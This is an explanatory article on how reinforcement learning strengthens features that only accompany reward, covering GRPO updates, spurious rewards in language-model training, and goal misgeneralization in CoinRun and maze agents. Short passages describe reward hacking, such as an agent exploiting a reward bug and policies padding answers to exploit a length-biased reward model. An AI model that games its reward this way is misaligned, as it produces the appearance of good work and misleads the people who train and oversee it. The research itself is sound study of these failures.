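# Spurious feature learning from reward correlations in reinforcement learning

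## Why a reward does not say what earned it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and changes so that actions that came before high rewards become more likely. The reward measures how good the result was, but not what caused it. If some feature of the situation happens to accompany success without contributing to it, the program can learn to depend on that feature as well as, or instead of, the one that mattered. Researchers call such features spurious, and have found simulated robots and language models that rely on them.

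In a hypothetical game, an agent moves around a room of coloured tiles and gets one point for picking up a key. In every training room, the key lies on the only red tile. After thousands of rounds, the agent walks straight to the key, as its designers wanted. But it could be following either of two rules, "go to the key" or "go to the red tile". Both produce the same steps and earn the same points in every training room, so the reward cannot favour one over the other, however long training in these rooms continues. If a new room has the key on a grey tile and nothing on the red tile, the two rules send the agent to different places. Which way it goes depends on factors other than the reward, such as the network's random starting weights or how much more easily it learns to detect colour than shape.

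### One update, in words

The *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). A *rollout* is one sampled run of the policy, such as a round in the key room or one full response. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of the agent's goal, which is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

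Raw reward is a poor guide to how to change the policy, because some situations are easy. Most methods therefore compare the reward with what the policy usually earns from the same situation. The *value* of a situation is the average total reward that the policy collects from there, and the *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than that average. An agent standing beside the key nearly always gets its point, so the actions that earn it there have almost no advantage, but actions that earn the same point from a far corner, where the agent usually runs out of time, have a large advantage.

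A policy-gradient method turns these numbers into a change in the network. The basic version is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It runs the policy and records every action. For each action, it computes the small change to the network's weights that would make that action more probable in that situation. It multiplies this change by the reward that followed, adds up the results over the rollout, and moves the weights a little in the direction of the sum. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that multiplying by the advantage, which is the reward minus the value, makes the estimate less noisy without changing the direction of the update on average. The update then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable, without using any information about why the reward was given.

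Estimating values normally takes a second network about as large as the policy, a heavy burden when the policy is a language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a way round this, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses (64 of them in that work), each response gets a reward, and the group itself serves as the yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

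Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose a model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If all four had been right, every reward would have equaled the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from the group. How informative the estimate is depends on the size of the group and how much its rewards differ, as *OR Else* (2026) points out.

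GRPO then applies that one number to every token of the response. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) restates this property before trying to relax it. The decisive step of the calculation, a polite opening phrase, and a false start that the model later corrected all get +1.73. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the group-based approach, with GRPO as its representative, as the dominant one for training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the code.

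For many tasks, no such check is possible. Instead, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, train a separate network, the *reward model*, to give the preferred response the higher score, and use that score as the reward. They often add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the policy from before reinforcement learning began.

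### Which action, and which feature

*Credit assignment* means working out what a reward should strengthen, and it covers two problems that people often treat as one.

A reward that follows many actions does not show which of them earned it. When a chess player wins after sixty moves, for example, the win does not identify the moves responsible. Marvin Minsky posed this problem for machines in 1961, and Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a small decision problem in which the first action settles the outcome and later choices have no effect. REINFORCE can use the fact that an action cannot affect a reward that arrived before it, so the derivation in Wang and colleagues drops the terms that pair actions with earlier rewards. But when the only reward comes at the end of the rollout, every action precedes it and no terms can be dropped. All the actions then contribute to the update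 whatever their influence on the outcome, as *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) observes, and the variance of the estimate grows with their number, though better methods for assigning credit over time exist.

Even a perfect method for assigning credit to individual steps would not show whether the key earned the reward. Suppose the method established that the agent's last step earned the point. That step took the agent onto the key and a red tile at the same moment, so dividing the rollout into finer moments cannot show which feature of the situation mattered.

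Neuroscientists, who study both problems in animals, distinguish between them. *Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model* (González-Redondo, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses "temporal credit assignment" for past events and "structural credit assignment" for the choice among many simultaneous inputs. (Pignatelli and colleagues use "structural" for the credit due to individual parameters of a network; "credit over time" and "credit over features" avoid the clash.) González-Redondo and colleagues simulated the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions, and presented the model with one relevant stimulus together with up to eight distractors. The distractors slowed learning, but the model still learned the right pairing of stimulus and action. This is only partly reassuring, because just one stimulus predicted reward, and over many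 trials the distractors appeared as often before failure as before success. The red tile does not, so more trials would not reveal it as a distractor.

Research on animal learning has long recognized that cues that occur alongside reward can mislead. Stolyarova (2018), in *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex*, notes that a non-specific reward signal can reinforce cues that occurred close to a good outcome but did not contribute to it. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* gives an everyday example in which a guest who praises the seasoning gives the cook something to repeat, while "great dinner!" leaves open which part of the meal earned the compliment. The paper presents this as an example of assigning credit over time, which fits because the cook did many things in sequence. The example applies equally to features,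 since a cook who knows that the sauce won the praise may still not know whether the salt or the lemon was responsible.

### Causal and spurious features

A feature is *causal* if changing it alone would change the reward. It is *spurious* if it co-occurs with reward in training but changing it alone would not change the intended reward. Suppose an agent earns a point for stepping on a red tile where a key lies. If we repaint the tile grey and leave the key in place, the agent still earns the point there. If we restore the red and move the key, the agent earns the point at the key's new location instead. The tile's color is therefore spurious, and the key's location is causal. Two situations that differ only in the feature being tested form a *counterfactual pair*.

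In causal theory, Judea Pearl's *do-operator* marks a variable that someone has set, whereas ordinary conditional probability describes what is observed. Say the room has 25 tiles. During training, every step onto red earns a point, so the probability of a point given red is 1. Now suppose someone picks a tile at random, paints it red whatever its colour was before, and places the agent on it. Painting the tile does not move the key, so the probability of a point given do(red) is 1 in 25. It is the same given do(grey), so colour has no effect on reward even though it predicts reward perfectly during training.

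An agent can perform flawlessly in training and still be wrong about every such intervention. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) uses the term "spurious success" for a correct outcome from an incorrect causal model, and treats the resulting reward as entrenching the error.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, extended the experiment to a language model. They split each input into causal features and a spurious attribute, and used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters on factual questions, which benefit from web search, and mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python code. In one run, every factual question in training began with a tag imitating the label of a web index. They then tested the model on school mathematics problems with and without the tag. Its search call rate was 0.9% without the tag and 40.1% with it. Such a habit can survive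 training because accuracy hardly differed (84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it), and a model that searches, ignores the result and answers correctly still receives the full reward. They therefore define a spurious tool call as one that the cue makes more likely and that gives no benefit on the task. The experiment used one base model and one random seed per run, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figures.

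When a spurious feature correlates with reward, credit from the reward can reach that feature, which is called *leakage*, but this does not always happen. In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues attached tags that suggested programming to the mathematics problems with the same regularity, and the model showed no comparable rise in needless Python calls on factual questions. This result counts against the common overstatement, found in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that standard agents "exploit any feature correlated with reward".

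The definitions simplify reality in a few ways. Features do not always change alone, since adding a missing fact to an answer also makes the answer longer. The theoretical analysis in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) varies one causal attribute while fixing the others, and has to assume that no spurious attribute is a consequence of a causal one, an assumption that length can violate. A feature may also matter in one context but not in another. The word "intended" is necessary in the definition of a spurious feature because the reward that designers have in mind can differ from the reward that the training program gives.

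Correlations between spurious features and reward have three sources. The training environment can contain them, as when the key is on red in every room. The agent's own policy can create them, since an agent that always takes the same route sees the same things before every reward. A reward model can also learn them from its preference data, for instance when people preferred more complete answers and those answers were also longer.

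### Reward hacking and overfitting

In reward hacking, a policy exploits a flawed reward to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. Suppose a bug in the key room gives a point for every pick-up, even when the agent has just dropped the key. An agent that stands still, dropping and lifting the key, is exploiting a fault in the reward. It has not learned a spurious correlation, because lifting the key does cause the points. In the red tile example, the reward is correct, but the policy can still go wrong in a new room. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use the term *goal misgeneralization* for such cases, where the true reward was present throughout training and the agent failed outside it.

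Spurious feature learning and reward hacking are linked through the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) diagrams an arrow from features such as length and style to the predicted reward, and identifies that arrow as the route to reward hacking. Making an answer longer does raise its score, so length is causal for the reward that the policy receives but spurious for the reward that people intended. The reward model has therefore learned a spurious feature, and a policy that pads its answers has correctly learned that length raises its reward. Whether to call this spurious learning or hacking depends largely on which of the two networks one is describing.

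Learning a spurious feature is different from overfitting. A network overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on new examples from the same source, so engineers hold some examples back to test for it. A network that relies on a spurious feature still does well on this test, because the held-back examples contain the same correlation. Tien and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated robots. For a task in which an arm had to reach a target, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of movements, and it ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly. Policies trained on its scores reached the target 10% of the time, against 82.7% for policies trained on the true reward. The reinforcement learning had still optimised the learned reward: the reward model gave an average score of 45.0 to the bad policy, which folded the arm up and spun it,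 and 3.4 to the good one.

The error in their feeding task was subtler because the reward model learned a relevant quantity in the wrong form. It learned the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the absolute distance. The spoon approached the mouth from the front in most of the training data, so little of the data distinguished the two. As a result, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

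Spurious learning and overfitting overlap when data are scarce. If an agent trains in only ten rooms, the key may happen to lie near the north wall in all ten. More rooms from the same generator would remove that coincidence but not the link with the red tile. Tien and colleagues found some of this overlap in the reaching task, where removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy and slightly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons, so the data contained some evidence against relying on those inputs. But across their experiments, held-out accuracy poorly predicted how the policy would behave, and some reward models that scored above 99% still produced bad policies.

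## How an update strengthens features that only accompany reward

A policy update can make a feature more common even if the feature has never affected a reward. A short calculation shows how fast the feature spreads and when it stops spreading.

Take one prompt, and let $p_0(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ before training. Suppose that training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward $r(y)$:

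$$p_\eta(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z(\eta)}$$

Here $Z(\eta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and $\eta$ measures how far training has gone. At $\eta = 0$, the policy is unchanged. At $\eta = 1$, the probability of a response with reward 1 relative to one with reward 0 has grown by a factor of about 2.7. The same formula gives the optimal policy when the objective is expected reward minus a KL penalty of weight $1/\eta$, so a small $\eta$ corresponds to a heavy penalty.

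Now pick a feature $f(y)$ that equals 1 if the response has it and 0 if not. As $\eta$ grows, the logarithm of a response's probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. Multiplying that rate by $f$ and averaging over all responses gives the rate at which the feature's frequency changes:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[f] = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[f\,(r - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r])\big] = \operatorname{Cov}_\eta(f, r)$$

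For a feature with frequency $q$, this covariance is $q(1-q)$ times the difference in average reward between responses with the feature and responses without it. If two features have the same covariance, they rise at the same rate, even if one raises the reward and the other only tends to appear in better responses.

### A tic that comes along with correct answers

Suppose that half of a model's answers to a maths problem are correct. A verbal tic, such as opening with "Great question", occurs in 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so it occurs in 20% of all answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The initial covariance between the tic and the reward is 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the tic's frequency at first rises at a rate of 5 percentage points per unit of $\eta$. By $\eta = 1$, the share of correct answers has risen from 50% to 73.1%, and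 the tic occurs in 0.3 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269, or 24.6%, of all answers.

The tic's frequency can never pass 30%, its share among correct answers. All correct answers earn the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves that share unchanged. As nearly all answers become correct, the reward stops varying and its covariance with the tic shrinks to zero.

If raters slightly prefer a warm opening, the tic might add a bonus of 0.2 to the reward. A correct answer with the tic would then get a reward of 1.2 and one without it would get 1, so the ratio of the first kind to the second would grow by a factor of $e^{0.2\eta}$.

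| $\eta$ | Tic frequency, no bonus | Tic frequency, bonus of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 24.6% | 28.5% |
| 3 | 29.1% | 42.7% |
| 10 | 30.0% | 76.0% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 95.9% |

At $\eta = 1$ the tic's frequency differs by only four points between the two cases, which a developer could easily miss, but with the bonus it is heading toward 100%. The tic is spurious without the bonus, rising only because it accompanies correct answers, whereas the bonus makes it a cause of the reward that training gives, even if nobody intended that. If training follows the formula exactly, the tic's frequency among correct answers distinguishes the two cases, since it stays flat without the bonus and climbs with it. Real training departs from the formula, sometimes by enough to make this test unreliable.

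### Which updates follow the rule

The covariance rule is exact for the natural policy gradient if the method takes very small steps, uses the true expected rewards, and can adjust each response's probability separately. This method measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. Ordinary gradient methods instead measure it by how much the network's weights change, so a step's effect depends on how the weights encode the probabilities.

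The difference is easiest to see in a policy that stores one number, a *logit*, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that the natural gradient raises each logit at a rate equal to that option's reward, which reproduces the formula above. Each option's probability then grows in proportion to its current size and to how far the option's reward exceeds the average. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how fitter types spread through a population. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the same equivalence for discrete steps when every situation has its own table of logits. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives it for an idealised, continuous version of PPO, the algorithm that GRPO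 modifies, although that result replaces the true value of each action with an estimate.

With the ordinary gradient, an option's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The extra factor of probability favours options that are already common. In the example, the options are the four kinds of answer (correct or wrong, with or without the tic). Correct answers start at 35% without the tic and 15% with it, so the logit for those without it grows more than twice as fast, although both kinds earn the same reward. The tic's share of the correct answers therefore falls below its initial 30%. If the tic had started in 70% of the correct answers, its share would have risen above 70%.

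GRPO is an even rougher approximation. Multiplying each response's advantage by $f$ and averaging over the group gives the sample covariance of $f$ and reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The update usually goes in the direction the rule gives, but the step size varies between prompts, and small groups make the estimate noisy.

### What shared weights change

A language model computes the probability of every response to every prompt from the same weights, rather than having a separate logit for each. A change to the weights that makes one response more likely therefore alters the probabilities of others too.

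A model with two adjustable numbers shows the consequence. The first, $a$, multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^a$, and the second, $b$, multiplies the probability of every answer that contains the tic by $e^b$, whatever the prompt. Only correctness is rewarded. The ordinary policy gradient raises $a$ at a rate equal to the variance of correctness, which starts at 0.25, and raises $b$ at a rate equal to the covariance between the tic and correctness, which starts at 0.05. So $b$ initially grows a fifth as fast as $a$, and once it is above zero, the tic becomes more common even among correct answers. The tic occurs in 35% of them when $a$ reaches 1 and 62% when $a$ reaches 5, whereas the original formula would have capped it at 30%; that cap no longer applies.

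The natural gradient would leave $b$ at zero here, because it changes each number in proportion to its feature's coefficient in a regression of reward on the features, and correctness alone accounts for the whole reward. A KL penalty would also bring $b$ back to zero if training ran long enough, because the best policy under the penalty has $a = \eta$ and $b = 0$. In practice these protections are weak, since developers rarely train large networks with an exact natural gradient and many recent runs leave out the penalty. More seriously, both work only if the network can represent correctness. If it cannot distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones on some problems, $a$ has no effect on those problems and raising $b$ is the only way to earn more reward, so even the natural gradient will raise $b$. The result then depends largely on which feature is easier for the network to use.

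The number $b$ applies to every prompt, so training on maths problems also makes the tic more common in answers about cooking, where it never accompanied reward. Real networks share weights across prompts less completely, so the spread depends on how much the weights that produce the tic after a maths problem overlap with those that produce it elsewhere. Researchers have measured such spread in several language models.

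### Credit from prediction errors

Agents that learn values share out credit differently, because they learn from the error in a prediction. The simplest version is the *delta rule*, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner used in 1972 to explain how animals learn that a signal predicts food or shock. The learner gives each cue $i$ a weight $w_i$. It predicts the reward by adding up the weights of the cues present, each multiplied by the strength $x_i$ of its input, and then corrects every weight in proportion to the same error:

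$$V = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \alpha\, x_i\,(r - V)$$

In the key room, the key and the red tile always appear together, and the reward is 1. Both inputs are 1, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. On the first trial, the prediction is 0, the error is 1, and both weights rise to 0.1. On the second, the prediction is 0.2, the error is 0.8, and both weights rise to 0.18. Learning stops when the weights add up to 1, which leaves the tile with a weight of 0.5, the same as the key, even though the tile doesn't contribute to the reward.

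If the tile's input is twice as strong, perhaps because it fills more of the camera image, its weight changes twice as fast and each unit of weight adds twice as much to the prediction. The weights settle at 0.4 for the tile and 0.2 for the key, so the agent predicts 0.8 of a point when it sees a bare red tile and only 0.2 when it sees the key on a grey tile. In general, each cue's share of the predicted value is proportional to the square of its input, so modest differences in strength have a large effect on credit.

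The order of training matters as well. Suppose the agent first trains with the key on grey tiles until the key's weight is 1, and then finds the key on red tiles. The key already predicts the whole reward, so the error is zero and the red tile gains no weight. Psychologists call this *blocking*. Leon Kamin described it in rats in the late 1960s. The rats first learned to expect a shock after one signal, then received the shock after that signal and a new one together. They showed little fear of the new signal alone. Blocking protects the learner only if the causal cue comes first. An agent that first learns from rooms where a red tile alone predicts the point will learn nothing about the key when it later appears with the tile. If the key's weight has reached only 0.6 when the red tile is introduced, the two cues split the remaining 0.4 equally, and the tile ends with 0.2.

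Prediction errors can also remove credit that a feature gained by accompanying reward. When the delta rule is applied to the maths answers, with correctness and the tic as the two cues, the tic's weight rises at first because the tic often accompanies reward. Wrong answers with the tic then earn less than predicted, and these errors push the weight back down to zero. The leakage is permanent only if the two cues always occur together. The policy update in the two-number model lacks this correction because it compares each reward with the average for the prompt, which is the same for responses with and without the tic. So $b$ can keep growing even though correctness already explains the reward.

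### Rewards with no information

Suppose that a coin toss decides every reward. The true covariance between reward and any feature is then zero, but the sample covariance will almost never be zero. For a tic that appears in 20% of answers, the chance covariance in a group of 16 answers is typically about 0.05 in size, as large as the genuine covariance in the worked example. One group is therefore too small to distinguish a real correlation from luck. Averaged over 64 such groups, the chance covariance shrinks to about 0.006, and the next batch is equally likely to push the tic's frequency in the opposite direction.

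*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) treats the natural policy gradient under noisy rewards as a drift towards the best action plus random diffusion. Over $n$ small updates, the accumulated drift grows about $n$-fold and the accumulated noise only about $\sqrt{n}$-fold, so real correlations eventually outweigh the noise. With coin-toss rewards there is no drift, so the policy should wander, getting better no more often than worse.

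In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training. True rewards added 29.1 percentage points, rewards for matching labels known to be wrong added 24.1, and coin-toss rewards added 21.4. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it penalised the answers that lost the coin toss, and these were correct as often as the ones it rewarded. The fact that many rewarded answers were correct therefore doesn't explain the gain from coin-toss rewards.

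The model initially wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on those answers and at most 35% on the rest. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 95%. The covariance rule does not predict this increase, because writing code had no correlation with the reward. Llama and OLMo models, which had no helpful habit of writing code, gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

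Shao and colleagues proposed that the update was biased by a safeguard called *clipping*. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the batch was sampled, clipping cancels any further upward push, and it does the same for downward pushes after a fall of more than 20%. Within those limits, random upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Beyond either limit, only pushes back towards the original probability remain. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks its increase. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. The net effect favours tokens that were already likely, and therefore habits such as writing code.

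When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, the reliable gain disappeared, though some unclipped runs still reached high accuracy by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in their first version, from June 2025, but present clipping bias as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. But this comparison ignores direction. The unclipped part averages out to zero under random rewards, so a small correction that always pushes the same way could still dominate over hundreds of steps. Their repeated runs are better evidence. Accuracy often improved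 without clipping and sometimes fell with it. A version of Llama 8B distilled from a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded at around step 150.

They did find that clipping affects *entropy*, which measures how varied a policy's responses are. The covariance rule applies to entropy too, with the logarithm of a response's probability in place of $f$. If likely responses earn more than unlikely ones, entropy falls. By this rule, random rewards should leave entropy unchanged, but in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B it fell with clipping and rose without it. This is partly because the rule ignores effects proportional to the square of the step size, which do not average out. For a choice between two options, they show that random unclipped updates lower entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below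 0.824 and raise it otherwise.

The paper's explanation for the gains is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Damage here means the push towards correct answers that true rewards would have given, minus the push that random rewards gave. In a group of 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 units when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But random rewards give correct answers no push on average, so the expected damage is just the push that true rewards would have given. The calculation helps to explain why strong models are steadier under random rewards, but it doesn't explain the gains.

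Memorised benchmark problems may explain the gain from random rewards. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It could not do this for any problem in a benchmark released after the model. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, true rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Some of the original gain also came from the model adjusting to the prompt format, since it had scored better without the chat template before training.

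Memorised problems cannot be the full explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, then tested them on synthetic arithmetic. One version came from the end of main pre-training, and the other had trained on a further 5 billion tokens of selected, task-focused text. When the responses came from the earlier version, it gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs, and the later version gained 4.5. The later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier version's best run ended at 9.5%. Because the responses and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the weights each version started with.

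If one run in 16 gained 66.5 points and the average gain was 4.5, the other fifteen gained only about 0.4 points on average. This looks more like a random walk that occasionally reaches a useful habit than steady improvement. Mao and colleagues use the best results to measure what a model could reach without being told which answers are correct, but choosing the best run by its accuracy requires the correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, treats the question as open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

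### Narrow and broad prompts

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 on either a narrow or a broad set of prompts, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. For Qwen, the narrow set was 100 problems from DeepScaleR, the maths collection that Shao and colleagues had used, and the broad set was 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. For OLMo, the narrow set was 100 maths problems and the broad set was 10,000 prompts divided equally between maths, coding and following instructions. Every 50 steps, they measured the probability that the OLMo models assigned to a fixed set of responses from before training.

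Qwen improved with the narrow set, in line with the earlier result, and its entropy stayed low. With the broad set, it barely improved on the MATH benchmark and got worse on AMC competition problems, and its entropy jumped at the first step.

The same sharpening can do harm, as it did with OLMo. When the supervised fine-tuned version was trained on the broad set, its entropy shot up at around step 400, and its scores collapsed on school maths, general knowledge and instruction following. When it was trained on the narrow set, which covered only school maths, its entropy fell slightly, meaning it became more certain of its answers, but its accuracy on school maths dropped from 86% to about 32%. Its general knowledge score slipped only from about 65% to 62%, and its instruction following score from 79% to 77%.

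Clay and colleagues attribute this to likely responses receiving more of the accidental rewards because the model samples them more often. Training on a narrow set of prompts repeats the process until the policy settles on what it already tended to do. This helps Qwen, whose usual approach to maths problems works, but hurts a model whose usual approach does not. The account is incomplete for any method that subtracts the group's average reward, since likely responses then receive more of the accidental penalties too. Clipping does not obviously explain the OLMo runs either, because their rollouts always came from the current policy, leaving little to clip. Second-order effects like those Chen and colleagues calculated could contribute, but nobody has shown that they are large enough.

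The comparison also changes several things at once. The narrow sets had a hundredth as many prompts, each repeated far more often, and covered a single subject. Training on 10,000 maths problems, or on 100 prompts on mixed subjects, would help show which of these differences matters.

A habit can spread during training without any correlation with reward, which makes leakage hard to identify. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious-reward runs as a control. If a habit increases as much under random rewards as under the real ones, its correlation with the real reward is probably not the cause.

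## Correlations present in the training environment

The designer of a training environment decides, often without noticing, which features appear together. If two features are always present together and absent together, such as a key and a red tile, they have the same covariance with the reward, so the reward cannot favour either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that which rule the network learns then depends on chance and on the network's *inductive biases*, meaning the kinds of rule it learns most readily.

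### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

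They called this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them for the wrong goal. Getting stuck or wandering about would instead be a failure of capability. To separate the two, they calculated the probability that a path came from something pursuing a goal rather than from a fixed set of reactions to nearby squares. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old location and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on watching the agent.

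Training on 100,000 different levels did not prevent the problem, because the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels, where an agent that ran to the end could miss the only reward. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels (2,000 of the 100,000) made agents miss it far less often, and larger percentages helped more.

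An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so both groups compared their agents' results with what would happen if the coin were invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that even the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found almost identical scores with visible and invisible coins, which suggests that the coin had no influence. In both experiments, the agent had mostly learned to run right.

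The replication also varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. When Shah and colleagues placed it anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level, including the first 80%, where it had never seen one. This small variation was enough because an agent that relied on the coin's appearance could find it equally well at any position.

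Other games needed more variation in training before agents stopped relying on the spurious feature. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner, the agent still relied on location, even though going to the corner no longer reliably found the cheese. This continued until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid world where an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without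 monsters, did not do this. The 25-step episodes did contain information that could have distinguished the two goals, since the agent sometimes earned points for apples but never for shields. However, an agent that always preferred shields did well enough in those episodes that training did not remove the preference.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores agents on the suspected wrong goal, which is never used as a training reward, because a low test score alone does not show which goal an agent is following, or whether it is following any. One of its tests uses a game from Langosco and colleagues in which an agent collects keys to open chests, and only the chests earn points. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out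 of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The 2025 paper's test levels have at most three chests within reach, so an agent gains nothing by carrying more than three keys. Agents that scored badly on chests accumulated keys, which supports the explanation that they had learned the wrong goal but could still play competently.

### Which feature wins

Different parts of an agent can learn different rules from the same training run. Langosco and colleagues used PPO, which trains a policy together with a *critic* that estimates the value of each situation. They tested the CoinRun critic on 950 images and found that it gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 episodes where it got that far. The critic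 had learned to value being at the wall, and the policy had learned to move right. Moving right leads to the wall in the training levels, so the rewards there did not distinguish between the two rules.

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. A test with one pair of objects is weak evidence about colours and shapes in general, and a larger experiment found the opposite tendency.

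Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained one agent on each of 12 goals, which combined three colours with four shapes, then trained copies of those agents on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a score similar to a chess rating, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs they had held back.

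Shape generally had more influence than colour. Of all the features, the cross shape had the most influence and black had the least. This fits earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network used in the study, but Langosco and colleagues' agents also had convolutional layers and favoured colour. The particular colours and shapes, and how the network responds to each, probably matter more than whether a feature is a colour or a shape.

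Brown and Young built a small model of how these preferences form. It gives each feature a *salience*, which sets how fast the agent learns to value it, and treats the value of an object as the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level $V$. If all values start at zero and training on one feature does not affect the value of another, their equations reduce to a simple rule for a goal whose features have saliences $s_1, s_2, \dots$:

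$$\text{value of feature } i = V\,\frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

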